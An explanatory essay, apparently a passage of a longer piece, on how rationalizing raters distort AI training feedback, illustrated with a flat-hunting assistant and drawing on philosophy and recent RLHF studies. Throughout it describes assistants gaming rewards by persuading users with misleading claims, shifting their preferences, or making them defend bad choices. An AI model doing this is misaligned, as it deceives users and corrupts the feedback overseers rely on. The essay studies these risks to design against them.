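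Turtel and colleagues trained the model on 5,120 questions with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025, then tested it on later questions, including 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. On the Metaculus questions, the score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the model was little better than that before training. Its calibration error, the typical gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from about 22 to 10 percentage points. It also did better than a related model seven times its size.

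The main advantage here is that the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Rationalization can't change whether a court ruled on a case by a certain date, for example. The developer also doesn't have to wait for outcomes, because the events are already over. *ReLiveGym* (2026) extends this idea to agents that act over several weeks of replayed events. In one version, the agent gets a note after each simulated day listing its earlier commitments and how they turned out. In another, three agents start together and the researchers drop the weaker ones after early checks. Judging an agent on its first two days risks outcome bias, because it can reward luck.

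These methods have limits that matter for the tenant. Turtel and colleagues tested only yes-or-no questions, and their model gave forecasts rather than advice. They all work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose platform generated the data, so an independent test would be useful. Their model's forecasts also had no effect on the events, whereas a flat-finding assistant's advice affects which flat the tenant takes. If the tenant takes flat A, nobody finds out what the same three months in flat B would have been like.

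Real events may therefore be most useful for improving the world model. A developer could train it to predict noise readings, repair requests and journey times in flats that people have rented, and then use it to describe both flats to a rater. This would correct some of the errors that an assistant could otherwise exploit, such as the missing freight trains. The developer would have to choose the events carefully, because a world model trained on questions like whether the tenant will rate flat A above 7 after three months would learn to predict the tenant's rationalizing along with the quality of the flat, even though such questions also have real yes-or-no answers.

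## How can rationalization be told apart from a genuine change of mind?

A tenant who expected to rate flat A at 4 and gives it an 8 after three months may be rationalizing, or may have found out that they like living near a station. Each of the four protocols favours another judgment over the tenant's 8: the tenant's earlier view, a stranger's view, the view of someone who doesn't know what happened, or the view of someone who has read a prediction. But people learn from experience, and only the tenant's 8 is based on having lived in flat A.

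In the shopping experiments, prices and a stated requirement determined how good a purchase was, but there is no comparable standard for how good a flat is for a particular person. If the tenant's tastes have changed, it isn't obvious whether the assistant should have served the old tastes or the new ones.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a common way of making decisions. In one example, she wonders whether to spend the evening working on a paper or go to a film, realizes that tomorrow she will be glad if she works, and concludes that she should work. "Glad" here means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whatever mood the person is in. The reasoning seems good in this case, but a fourteen-year-old girl could use it to conclude that she should have a baby now, because she would love the child and would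 not wish she had waited. Harman thinks the girl clearly should wait.

Spelled out, the reasoning has two premises and two conclusions:

1. I will later be glad that I made this choice, and my preference will be reasonable and won't rest on misleading evidence.
2. If I can expect to reasonably prefer something later, when I will be no worse at judging it, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
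4. So I should make it.

Harman rejects the second premise, which resembles a more plausible principle about beliefs. If you know that tomorrow you will reasonably believe it rained in the night, and you will be at least as well informed then, you might as well believe it today. This may work for beliefs because the truth they are supposed to match stays the same. Preferences can reasonably change because we come to love different people. The young mother may admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish she had, because she loves her child. Before conceiving, she has no child to love, so she doesn't have this reason to prefer having one now.

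Harman says the same about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. Twenty years later, they love a person whose character was shaped by being deaf, and they reasonably don't wish for a different one. Harman thinks they should still have chosen the implant, because the disadvantages of being deaf outweigh the benefits. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) replies that there isn't enough reason to believe this, and that many deaf people would reject it. The teenager's case doesn't depend on that dispute.

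A tenant can become attached in a similar way. Suppose they met their partner on the stairs of flat A. They are now glad they took the flat, with good reason, but this isn't evidence that the assistant searched well.

### Replies to Harman

One reply is that the teenager would be glad either way. If she waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties, she will be glad she waited, because otherwise Tommy wouldn't exist. The reasoning then supports two opposite conclusions, so something must be wrong with it. Harman agrees but thinks this doesn't explain the mistake. People who expect to be happy with either option often conclude that both are reasonable, but having a baby at fourteen is not a reasonable option.

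The teenager also can't simply pick the option that would make her more glad. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and barely copes. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, yet Mary would be intensely glad to have had that child and only mildly glad to have prudently stopped at four. Similarly, if one tenant gives a flat a 9 and another gives theirs an 8, a developer can't conclude that the first got the better flat, because the 9 may reflect attachment.

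Caspar Hare, another philosopher, suggested to Harman that a preference can't justify a choice if it will exist only because of that choice. Harman objects that this rule may not cover every case. A person might reasonably wish they hadn't taken an action if they took it, and be glad if they avoided it, even though taking it was right. The preference for not acting would then exist whatever the person did, so Hare's rule wouldn't exclude it, even though it would be a bad guide. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist. If they are rare, Hare's simpler rule would be enough for a developer in most cases.

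Harman thinks later gladness is usually a good reason to believe that a choice was right, unless something defeats it, such as misleading evidence, love for someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Howard is more suspicious. If the alternative to working on the paper is an evening with an old friend, you would be glad of either, so being glad you worked doesn't show that working was better, even though no great love or change of character is involved. Howard thinks people who appeal to later gladness have to compare it with the attitudes they would have had if they had chosen the other options.

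Howard is mainly interested in choices that people make for others, which is closer to an AI assistant's position. In one of her cases, taken from a story, a father broke his young son's legs so that the boy would walk comically. The son, by then an old circus clown, blessed his father for it. Even if the father had predicted his son's approval, it would not have justified breaking his legs.

### Adaptive preferences and experiences that change people

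The clown may have an adaptive preference, meaning one formed in response to having few options. Philosophers disagree about what makes such preferences suspect. According to Howard, Jon Elster looks at how the preference arose. A person's options shrink, and they unknowingly come to prefer something they can still have. The clown could no longer do most jobs, so his love of clowning might be a way of coping. Howard says Martha Nussbaum's account adds that the person must end up preferring a worse option.

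Suppose somebody else rents flat B, and the tenant then decides that quiet streets are dull. On Elster's account, this change of mind is suspect even if flat A is just as good. To call it suspect on Nussbaum's account, a developer must also know that flat A is worse, which is what the feedback was supposed to show. Elster's account therefore seems easier to apply, although it requires evidence about a process that the tenant can't observe.

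Howard also discusses an example from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist gives a patient shock therapy that replaces one of the patient's philosophical beliefs. The patient later approves of both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thinks this approval is irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist was justified. Howard thinks its relevance depends on whether the approval was merely implanted or the patient has developed values that they can defend without mentioning the treatment. After all, upbringing and luck cause everyone's values. But many rationalizers would pass this test, because they are good at finding reasons that sound independent.

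Sealing a judgment made before an experience protects it from rationalization, but the judgment can still be poorly informed. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as having a first child, which change what people value in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. Someone writing a forecast before the birth doesn't yet know what parenthood is like and may soon care about different things.

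In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that people can imagine parenthood, and that even if they couldn't, they could rationally choose whether to have children by relying on what parents tell them. She also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are already glad their children exist. The same objection applies to an AI system that learns about big decisions, such as emigrating, from reviews by people who have already made them.

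### Which self should the assistant serve?

An assistant that learns from later endorsement in effect acts on the expectation that its user will be glad afterwards. Carroll and colleagues make the problem precise by modeling a person whose way of evaluating things, θ, can change. By their definition, the AI influences the person if θ develops differently from how it would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best strategy under it influences the person.

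These invented ratings show how the tenant might judge three options before and after moving. Suppose the tenant's tastes change after the first month in the new flat but would stay the same without the move.

| Who is judging | Staying put | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant before any move | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Tenant used to flat A | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Tenant used to flat B | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives differ in whose judgment counts, so they recommend different things:

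| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The tenant in each month, as they are that month | Flat B over a few months, flat A over seven or more |
| Final reward | The tenant at the end | Flat A |
| Initial reward | The tenant before the move | Flat B |
| Natural shifts reward | The tenant as they would have become without the assistant | Flat B |
| Constrained real-time reward | The tenant in each month, but the assistant may not change how their tastes develop | Staying put |
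| Myopic reward | The tenant now, for the next month only | Flat B |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of the tenant the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer |
| ParetoUD | Every version the tenant could become | Flat B |

Final reward favours flat A because a tenant living there rates it 9, while a tenant living in flat B rates that flat 8. Real-time reward also favours changing the tenant, but only over a longer period. Flat A earns 3 in the first month and 9 in each later month, while flat B earns 8 every month, so flat A is ahead by 57 to 56 after seven months. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases with two possible states of mind and no way back. If the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could, real-time reward favours the change over a long enough period.

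Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, clickbait pleases people now but reduces their trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will keep serving it.

Serving a person's original preferences also has problems, though it looks safer. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this initial wish pushes him into poetry. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original judgment counts. In another example, Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the assistant learns his preferences. If he later loses interest in them, the assistant's best strategy is to revive that interest.

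ParetoUD allows only strategies that every version of the person considers at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among those, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. Flat A fails because the tenant before the move prefers staying put, but flat B passes. However, one possible version with odd tastes is enough to block a good move. If the tenant used to flat A came to find quiet streets unbearable and rated flat B at 4, flat B would fail too, and the assistant would be unable to act.

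The ratings don't show whether the tenant who has got used to flat A is rationalizing or has really come to like a busy neighbourhood. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. With the same mathematics, the AI's influence can look harmful or welcome depending on the story, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the correct objective.

### A constraint that a contented person always satisfies

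Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model by adding limits on how an AI may change people while it tries to improve their well-being. One limit is reflective endorsement. It requires

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's way of evaluating at the final time T, D is their dissatisfaction with τ from that standpoint, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the developer will tolerate. D is high if the person would, looking back, prefer some readily available change to what happened. The aim is to stop an AI from satisfying momentary wants that people later regret.

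Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure D. Suppose a developer takes the final tenant's rating of the best alternative and subtracts their rating of what happened, counting any negative result as 0. If the tenant moves to flat A, they rate it 9 and the best alternative 6, so D is 0. D is also 0 if they move to flat B. If they stay put, they rate their home 5 and flat B 8, so D is 3. With a tolerance of 1, the constraint permits either move but forbids staying put, which is the only outcome that leaves the tenant's judgment unchanged.

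If someone endorses whatever happens, D is 0 for every course of events, so the constraint excludes nothing. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment, but this person would pass that test too.

Kanwal and Tran's other constraints cover part of the gap. One requires that the AI not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, which would count against telling the tenant that the station is "barely audible". It wouldn't affect a tenant who knows how loud the trains are and has decided to like them. Another limits how far and how fast the AI may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline. The tenant's rating of flat A rose from 3 to 9, so a strict limit might rule it out. But it would also block a tenant who really had grown to love the place. And if the baseline is a human letting agent who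 would also have recommended flat A, the assistant has caused no extra shift. Kanwal and Tran accept that somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements.

### Sign 1: the person would have endorsed the opposite result

A developer cannot identify rationalization from an objective or constraint alone, so they need evidence about the particular change of mind. Four signs seem worth looking for, though each can mislead.

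The first sign of rationalization is that the tenant would have praised flat B just as warmly, because people who rationalize tend to approve of whatever they have. No one can observe the same tenant in both flats, but a developer can compare groups of tenants. When two flats are almost tied, the assistant could offer to pick one at random. If 90% of the tenants in each group then say their flat was the better choice, many of them would probably have said the same about the other flat.

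People can be equally glad of different outcomes without rationalizing. There is nothing wrong with the judgment of a parent who would have loved any child, and the parent doesn't have to believe that another child would have been a disappointment. A rationalizing tenant often does believe something like this about the other flat, and a developer can check whether it is true. If tenants in flat A remember the journey from flat B as forty minutes longer when it was twenty minutes longer, their gladness has probably affected their beliefs.

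For training, the developer may not need to tell the parent and the rationalizer apart, because the likelihood-ratio argument implies that neither one's approval is evidence of which choice was better.

### Sign 2: the reasons appeared only after the result

A developer can check for rationalization by comparing the tenant's review with the tenant's sealed list of criteria. If the list mentioned only quiet and the commute, but the review praises the lively neighbourhood, the new reason may be a rationalization.

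But some good reasons can't appear any earlier. A child who dreads piano lessons may later be glad of the lessons because they love playing, a reason they could hardly have given before they could play. The same is true of any experience that people can't imagine beforehand. An early reason isn't always genuine either, since people can start rationalizing before the move.

It helps to check whether the new reason applies to other choices. The developer could describe ten unfamiliar flats to the tenant, some lively and some quiet, and ask which they would prefer for their next move. If the tenant values liveliness only when talking about flat A, that reason is probably an excuse. If they now pick lively flats, their taste has probably changed, though this doesn't show that the change began with a discovery. In the choice-blindness studies, swapped photographs also influenced people's later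 choices.

### Sign 3: the approval fades without the sense of having chosen

If people like something because they chose it, they should like it less once they learn that they didn't really choose it. A lottery can test this honestly if tenants agree beforehand that the assistant may settle close calls that way. Among tenants whose flat was picked by lottery, the developer tells half before they rate it and the other half straight afterwards. If the first group's average rating is 6.5 and the second's is 7.5, believing that someone had picked the flat raised the average by about a point. Some of the difference might instead come from annoyance at the assistant for leaving the decision to chance, so the survey should ask about the flat and the assistant separately.

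Sometimes choosing is part of what makes the result good. Someone who gives £100 to a charity may be pleased about it for weeks. If they learn that the bank sent the money by mistake, they will lose much of that pleasure. They were never rationalizing, because they valued having given the money. A tenant might likewise value a home partly because they chose it.

The absence of this sign proves little, because people also rationalize things that they know they didn't choose, such as new policies.

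### Sign 4: no new information explains the change

A tenant who says "the windows block out more noise than I expected" has learned something. It is not obvious that a tenant has learned anything if they knew about the trains, heard exactly the noise they expected and now like the flat anyway. The developer could ask the tenant to list what they found out after moving in, then show the list to someone with similar criteria who hasn't chosen a flat. If those facts raise that person's rating of flat A from 4 to 7, they may also explain most of the change in the tenant's rating.

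Howard gives a counterexample, drawing on work by Franz Dietrich and Christian List. An evening with an old friend can make you care more about friendship, even if you learn nothing new about it, because the experience changes which considerations move you. The parent is another counterexample, since they could tell a stranger everything they know about their child without making the stranger love the child.

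New information can also be misleading, because after three months in any flat a tenant has learned hundreds of small facts, and a rationalizer can pick out the favourable ones. The developer should therefore check what the tenant leaves out, such as repairs they requested but didn't mention in the review.

### Several signs with one cause

Signs of rationalization can be counted as separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent. Suppose each sign is twice as common among rationalizers as among people who have really changed their minds, and that the two explanations are equally likely to begin with. Three independent signs would multiply the odds of rationalization by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, making its probability about 89%.

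But the parent shows three of the four signs. They would have loved any child, couldn't have given their reasons before the birth, and have no new fact that would persuade a stranger. All three follow from love, so together they may be hardly stronger evidence than one. One sign would give a probability of rationalization of only 67%, and even that is too high for someone whose love for their child is so easy to explain.

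A developer should therefore check whether a rater has become attached to the outcome before weighing the signs. Harman's young mother could be glad she had her child and still tell another fourteen-year-old to wait. This suggests asking the tenant whether they are glad to live in flat A, and then whether they would advise someone with their original criteria to take it. If the tenant answers yes to the first question and no to the second, the assistant probably chose badly, and the tenant can say so without having to regret their own life. A tenant who answers yes to both may be right or may be rationalizing. If the other evidence doesn't settle it, the developer should record the case as unresolved instead of counting it as a success.

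## When should raters see outcomes, and how can the protocols be combined?

If raters don't see how flat A turned out, luck can't sway them and they have no result to defend, but they must rely on forecasts that the assistant may have distorted. If they do see it, they learn about the five o'clock trains, but also about the burst pipe, which was bad luck, and which flat the tenant now lives in. Seeing the outcome therefore gives raters evidence they need about the likely consequences of the choice, along with information that tends to mislead them. The protocols can be combined by separating these two kinds of information.

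### Three raters of the same flat

Suppose the developer wants to know how good a choice flat A was, given what the assistant could have found out. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) defends this kind of standard and argues that scoring decisions by their outcomes makes sense only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities.

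One rater scores the plan before the outcome. The tenant, who in this version picked flat A from a shortlist, scores it after three months. An outsider scores it after reading about the same three months. These invented figures give each rater's errors in points on a ten-point scale:

| Rater | Constant bias | Random errors (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Early rater | 1 from the assistant's persuasion | 2 from forecasting |
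| Tenant, afterwards | 2.5 from self-defence | 1 from luck, 0.5 from other causes |
| Outsider, afterwards | None | 1 from luck, 1.5 from missing context |

A rater's typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared random errors. For the early rater, that is √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 points. The next table repeats the calculation with an assistant whose persuasion adds 3 points instead of 1, and with luck whose standard deviation is 3 instead of 1.

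| Rater | Ordinary case | Persuasive AI | Large luck | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rater | 2.24 | 3.61 | 2.24 | 3.61 |
| Tenant, afterwards | 2.74 | 2.74 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| Outsider, afterwards | 1.80 | 1.80 | 3.35 | 3.35 |

The outsider does best in the ordinary case. A persuasive assistant moves the early rater from second place to last, while large luck moves the early rater to first. If P is the persuasion bias and L is the standard deviation of luck, the outsider beats the early rater whenever

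L² < P² + 1.75

The outsider is more accurate until L reaches about 1.66 if P is 1, or about 3.28 if P is 3. So as AI systems get better at persuasion, developers should tolerate more luck in the ratings.

The tenant never comes first in this table, but with a persuasive assistant and ordinary luck, the tenant would be the best of the three if the outsider lost more than about 2.55 points from missing context.

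### Errors that training rewards

The rater with the smallest error isn't always the safest one to train on, because what the assistant learns depends on how the rating changes when it changes its behaviour.

Errors that are the same for every option cancel in a comparison. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the earlier formula for a Boltzmann-rational rater and depends only on the gap between two flats' scores. If self-defence adds 2.5 points to whichever flat a tenant lives in, both scores rise by 2.5 and the probability of preferring either flat stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that any shift that depends only on the prompt cancels in this way. The shift can still lift a bad flat's score over a fixed cutoff.

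Differences shared by all answers to a prompt can also make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts having better answers than others, which doesn't help anyone choose among four answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

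On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 captured 61.2% of the possible gain when it compared the two answers directly, but 21.1% when it scored each separately, mainly because the separate scores often tied. The set included 500 very easy pairs, which inflated both figures.

More data reduces random errors such as luck. Over 100 flats with large luck, the outsider's average error shrinks from 3.35 points to 0.34. The early rater's shrinks only from 2.24 to 1.02, because the 1-point persuasion bias never averages out. The developer needs 100 different flats, since the same bad luck would affect the ratings of 100 outsiders who all read about the same burst pipe. Random errors can do harm too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that noisy preferences made trained agents perform much worse, even though the reward models still scored well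 on test data.

The most dangerous errors are those the assistant can increase. If persuasion raises the early rater's score by 3 points instead of 1, the assistant gains 2 points without finding a better flat. If messages full of justifications raise the tenant's self-defence from 2.5 to 4, the assistant gains 1.5 points. But the assistant can't make the railway cancel its night trains, so training can't teach it to raise its score through luck. This is a reason to train on the outsider's ratings even in the large-luck column, where the early rater has the smaller error on any single flat.

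### What outcome information adds

Experiments with AI agents suggest that seeing later events can improve a judge's verdicts, if the developer asks the right question. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a text-based household game in which an agent might have to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. A judge model called JEV scored how much each action had helped. The researchers first showed JEV only the events up to that action, then added more of the later events. They ranked the actions in each run by score.

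In runs averaging about 17 actions, adding the immediate result moved actions by an average of 1.95 positions in the rankings, and adding the whole run moved them by 3.30. These changes don't measure how much the rankings improved.

In one run, showing JEV the first result made its judgment worse. The agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out again and then heated it. JEV's score for the premature placement rose from 0.79 out of 1 to 0.90 when it was shown the result. Its score for opening the microwave was 0.20 before it was shown any result, 0.18 after it was shown the door open, 0.66 after it was shown the agent heating the mug, and 0.76 after it was shown the whole run. A rater who sees only a tenant's first week in a flat could be misled in the same way.

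Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small model. The model completed 82.9% of tasks when JEV was given the whole run and scored each action on whether it had helped. It completed 69.3% when JEV was given the whole run and scored each action on whether the task would succeed, because JEV then gave nearly the same score to every action in a run. When JEV was given only the events up to each action, the model completed 78% to 79% of tasks with either kind of score. Training with rewards for the final result alone gave 72.8%, but that figure comes from an earlier paper, so the comparison with it is less direct than the others.

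*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) also found that the wording of the question mattered. The study inserted faults into an AI support agent's work without changing its final reply. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault, but flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the judge saw every step but assessed only the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than correct ones. When told to check each step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

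Better judgments don't guarantee better training. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) trained two copies of a model on the same household game. One copy's scores were based on the next observation and the final result, while for the other, fixed text replaced that information. After three training updates, the copy with hindsight was ahead by 1.56 percentage points on 128 tasks. After six, it was behind by 1.56 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.2 points behind to 7.0 ahead. Only 7 of the 96 training groups of attempts had any difference in rewards, so the model had little to learn from. The test found no clear benefit from hindsight, but it was far too small to rule one out.

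Training can also use the outcome together with a forecast. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues' *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), a model answers a question and then predicts whether its answer will turn out to be right. Training multiplies the usual loss by

1 + αξ

where ξ is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, and α sets the extra weight. On science questions, the share of predicted successes that were really failures ended at 34.2% with ordinary training and 20.9% with α at 0.5. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 63.0% to 65.7%. Giving the extra weight to random answers left the share at 33.3%, while giving it to every failure brought it down to 25.0%. So choosing the mismatches mattered, though upweighting failures achieved much of the effect.

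A wrong forecast can come from bad luck or from missing information, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues separate them with a standard formula:

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, c)] + Var(E[y | x, c])

where y is the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), x is what the forecaster knew, and c is what came to light later. Suppose half of the assistant's flats work out, so the variance is 0.25. A building survey would have shown that half the flats had a 90% chance of working out and the other half had 10%. Luck then accounts for 0.09 of the variance and the missing survey for 0.16. The training rule gives extra weight to both kinds of mismatch, because a single wrong forecast doesn't reveal its cause.

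Too much weight can also spoil the forecasts. With α at 2 in one conversation task, the model began to predict failure almost every time, so it looked less overconfident but forecast no better. In the tenant's case, the developer should again compare forecasts with facts such as the noise reading, not with the tenant's later rating.

### A combined procedure for the two flats

The following procedure shows raters the likely consequences of each flat, while keeping luck and the tenant's choice from influencing them.

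1. The tenant looks round a few flats and then seals a list of criteria. The developer saves the assistant's starting situation and fixes a rule for choosing alternatives.
2. After the assistant recommends a flat, a world model writes eight possible three-month histories for flat A and eight for flat B. It doesn't see the assistant's messages, and it includes mishaps as often as they really happen.
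3. Five uncommitted raters read the criteria and all sixteen histories without knowing which flat the tenant took. They decide which flat is better for this tenant, and the developer locks their answers.
4. Only then do these raters see the assistant's search and judge whether each step helped. Seeing it earlier would have revealed the recommendation.
5. Two other people read the assistant's messages and rate the flats without seeing any histories. Their ratings measure persuasion and never enter the training data.
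6. After three months, the tenant reports facts and gives an opinion. The developer uses the facts to improve the world model, stores the opinion separately and keeps it out of the reward.

Because the world model generates both sets of histories, raters can't identify flat A as the real outcome from a detail such as the trombonist, and they don't compare flat A's actual mishaps with an idealized account of flat B.

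Using several histories also reduces the effect of luck. If luck has a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging eight histories reduces it to about 1.06. Zhang's repeated runs give some idea of how many a developer might need. Zhang returned the household game to 172 earlier moments, tried different actions and let the agent continue from each. With one continuation per action, estimates of how much an action mattered had a correlation of 0.236 with an independent set of estimates. With sixteen, the correlation rose to 0.736. But the correlation between the rankings reached only 0.330, so the order of the actions still wasn't very reliable.

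Blinding is necessary even for an AI judge that can check the facts itself. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database. The judge that had also received a false "expert" assessment from an earlier check scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. This is another reason to keep the tenant's opinion out of an AI judge's prompt.

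### When the judgments disagree

If the two people who read the assistant's messages prefer flat A but the blinded raters prefer flat B, the developer should check what the assistant claimed about flat A. The developer should use the blinded judgment in training, because the assistant's messages couldn't influence it.

If the blinded raters prefer flat B but the tenant prefers flat A, the developer should ask what the tenant has found out since moving in. If the windows turn out to block most of the noise, for example, the world model can add that fact to flat A's histories and check whether flat B has similar windows. New raters can then judge the new histories. If they still prefer flat B, the case is unresolved.

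Deleting unresolved cases from the training data would let an assistant avoid penalties for bad flats by talking tenants into loving them, because those failures would become unresolved cases. It seems safer to keep the blinded judgment in training and to publish the share of unresolved cases alongside the success rate. Using the blinded judgment will sometimes penalize the assistant for a flat the tenant has good reason to love, so people should review a sample of these cases.

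If the blinded raters prefer flat A but the tenant regrets taking it, the tenant's complaint deserves close attention, because complaints provide most of the information when tenants approve by default. A complaint about a burst pipe needn't change the verdict, since the histories already include burst pipes at their usual rate. But if the complaint is about damp that never appeared in the histories, the developer should correct the world model and repeat the comparison.

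When the blinded raters are split, more raters will help only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among AI judges were not a dependable way to improve accuracy, because the judges' errors were related. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones when the developer averages their scores. With ρ at 0.3, nine judges are worth about 2.6. Mixing people with different kinds of AI model would probably help more than adding copies of one model.

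### What each judgment costs

People account for most of the cost. Suppose they earn $18 an hour. If the five blinded raters take ten minutes each and the two readers of the assistant's messages take five minutes each, their time costs $18. For a rough price for the simulations, Nakayashiki paid $543.41 for about 124,000 requests to language models in a study of lessons and luck, or 0.44 cents each. Three-month histories are longer, so at an assumed 5 cents each, sixteen would cost 80 cents. The total is $18.80 per comparison, excluding the tenant's time.

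Liang and colleagues trained their shopping chatbot on 10,000 comparisons, which would cost $188,000 at this price. The developer could instead use people for 500 comparisons and AI judges for the other 9,500. With seven requests to AI judges per comparison at Nakayashiki's average price, the total would be about $17,300. AI judging can be even cheaper. Liu and colleagues paid JEV's provider $22 to $30 per training run to score the actions in about 19,200 attempts.

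The blinded raters can finish before the tenant moves in, so training doesn't have to wait three months. Developers can use the tenant's later view to check the world model and the next version of the assistant.

### What can still go wrong

The procedure doesn't correct errors that the world model makes in every history, fill gaps in the tenant's criteria, or remove the assistant's incentive to please its raters.

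An AI judge may have learned in training how a case ended. *HindsightBench* (2026) warns that a language model asked about a decision from September 2008 can draw on training data about the following months. That data won't cover one tenant's flat, but it may include a rail line closure or a change in rent law. The benchmark's audit costs $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model, so a developer can afford to test for this before using cases with dates.

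A sealed list of criteria protects a returning user's judgment from the next outcome but not from the assistant's past influence. If the assistant persuaded the tenant last year that quiet streets are dull, the tenant may seal a new list this year that asks for a lively neighbourhood. By keeping the older lists, the developer could at least see that the tenant's criteria had moved in the assistant's favour.

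### An experiment to separate the components

A factorial experiment varies several components at once, so researchers can measure the effect of each one and see whether it depends on the others. The earlier example of a debatable fault, a slightly noisy fan, would suit such an experiment better than a flat. Suppose a shop sells two fans that differ only in how noisy they are, so the quieter one is better for almost anyone.

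The experiment would have three factors:

- **Rater:** the fan's owner, who paid with their own money, an outsider who knows which fan the owner bought, or an outsider who doesn't.
- **Criteria:** a list that the buyer sealed before shopping, or no list.
- **Consequences:** nothing from after the purchase, one real two-week history for each fan, or eight simulated histories for each.

Together these make 18 conditions. Owners can't be blind to their own purchase, so the design has three kinds of rater instead of varying ownership and blinding separately. Another buyer provides the real history of the fan the owner didn't buy.

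Within each condition, the researchers would randomly vary which fan the chatbot recommends, and whether it calls the noisy fan "barely audible" or gives the measured noise. They would also randomize whether the remote control breaks in the real history. This borrows from Nakayashiki's design, which paired both good and bad decisions with both successes and failures. Every rater would score both fans from 0 to 10.

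Comparing owners with outsiders who know about the purchase would measure the effect of owning the fan. Owners have also heard it running, so outsiders should spend time with both fans too. Comparing outsiders who know which fan the owner bought with outsiders who don't would measure the effect of that knowledge. If simulated hindsight works as intended, the phrase "barely audible" should raise the noisy fan's score when raters see no consequences and hardly affect it when they see eight histories. A broken remote should lower scores when raters see one real history.

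If scores have a standard deviation of 3, detecting a 1-point difference between two kinds of rater takes about 141 people of each kind, or 423 in all (about 24 per condition). Testing whether one component changes another's effect takes many more people. For example, detecting a 1-point change in the effect of "barely audible" between no consequences and eight histories would take about 1,129 people in those two groups and 1,694 overall. The larger experiment would be worth the money because it could show that one component adds nothing once the others are in place.

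### Correcting biased labels afterwards

A developer who already has thousands of tenant ratings might prefer to correct them statistically. If the earlier formula for rationalization were exactly right, the developer could solve it for the tenant's unrationalized rating:

v = (r − λc) / (1 − λ)

With r at 7, c at 8 and λ at 0.8, this recovers the true value of 3. But the answer depends heavily on λ. Guessing 0.7 would give 4.7, and guessing 0.85 would give 1.3. At λ = 0.8, the correction also multiplies random errors by five, so the developer still needs about 141 tenants per flat.

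Another method gives less weight to labels that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model estimate the probability D that bias had influenced each preference. The label's weight was

1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k is how sharply it falls.

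The test used questions about 29 cognitive biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. Three quarters of the training labels favored the biased answer. The model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before any training, 1.8% after ordinary training on these labels, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted weights. When five out of six labels favored the biased answer, the model trained with the adjusted weights chose correctly 53.5% of the time.

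The method gives a minority of good labels enough weight to outweigh the rest. If there are three biased labels for every good one, the reward model will favour the correct answer when a good label has more than three times the weight of a biased one. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a ratio of four, which is enough in this case but not with five biased labels for every good one. If nearly every tenant defends their own flat, there may be no minority of good labels to give more weight to.

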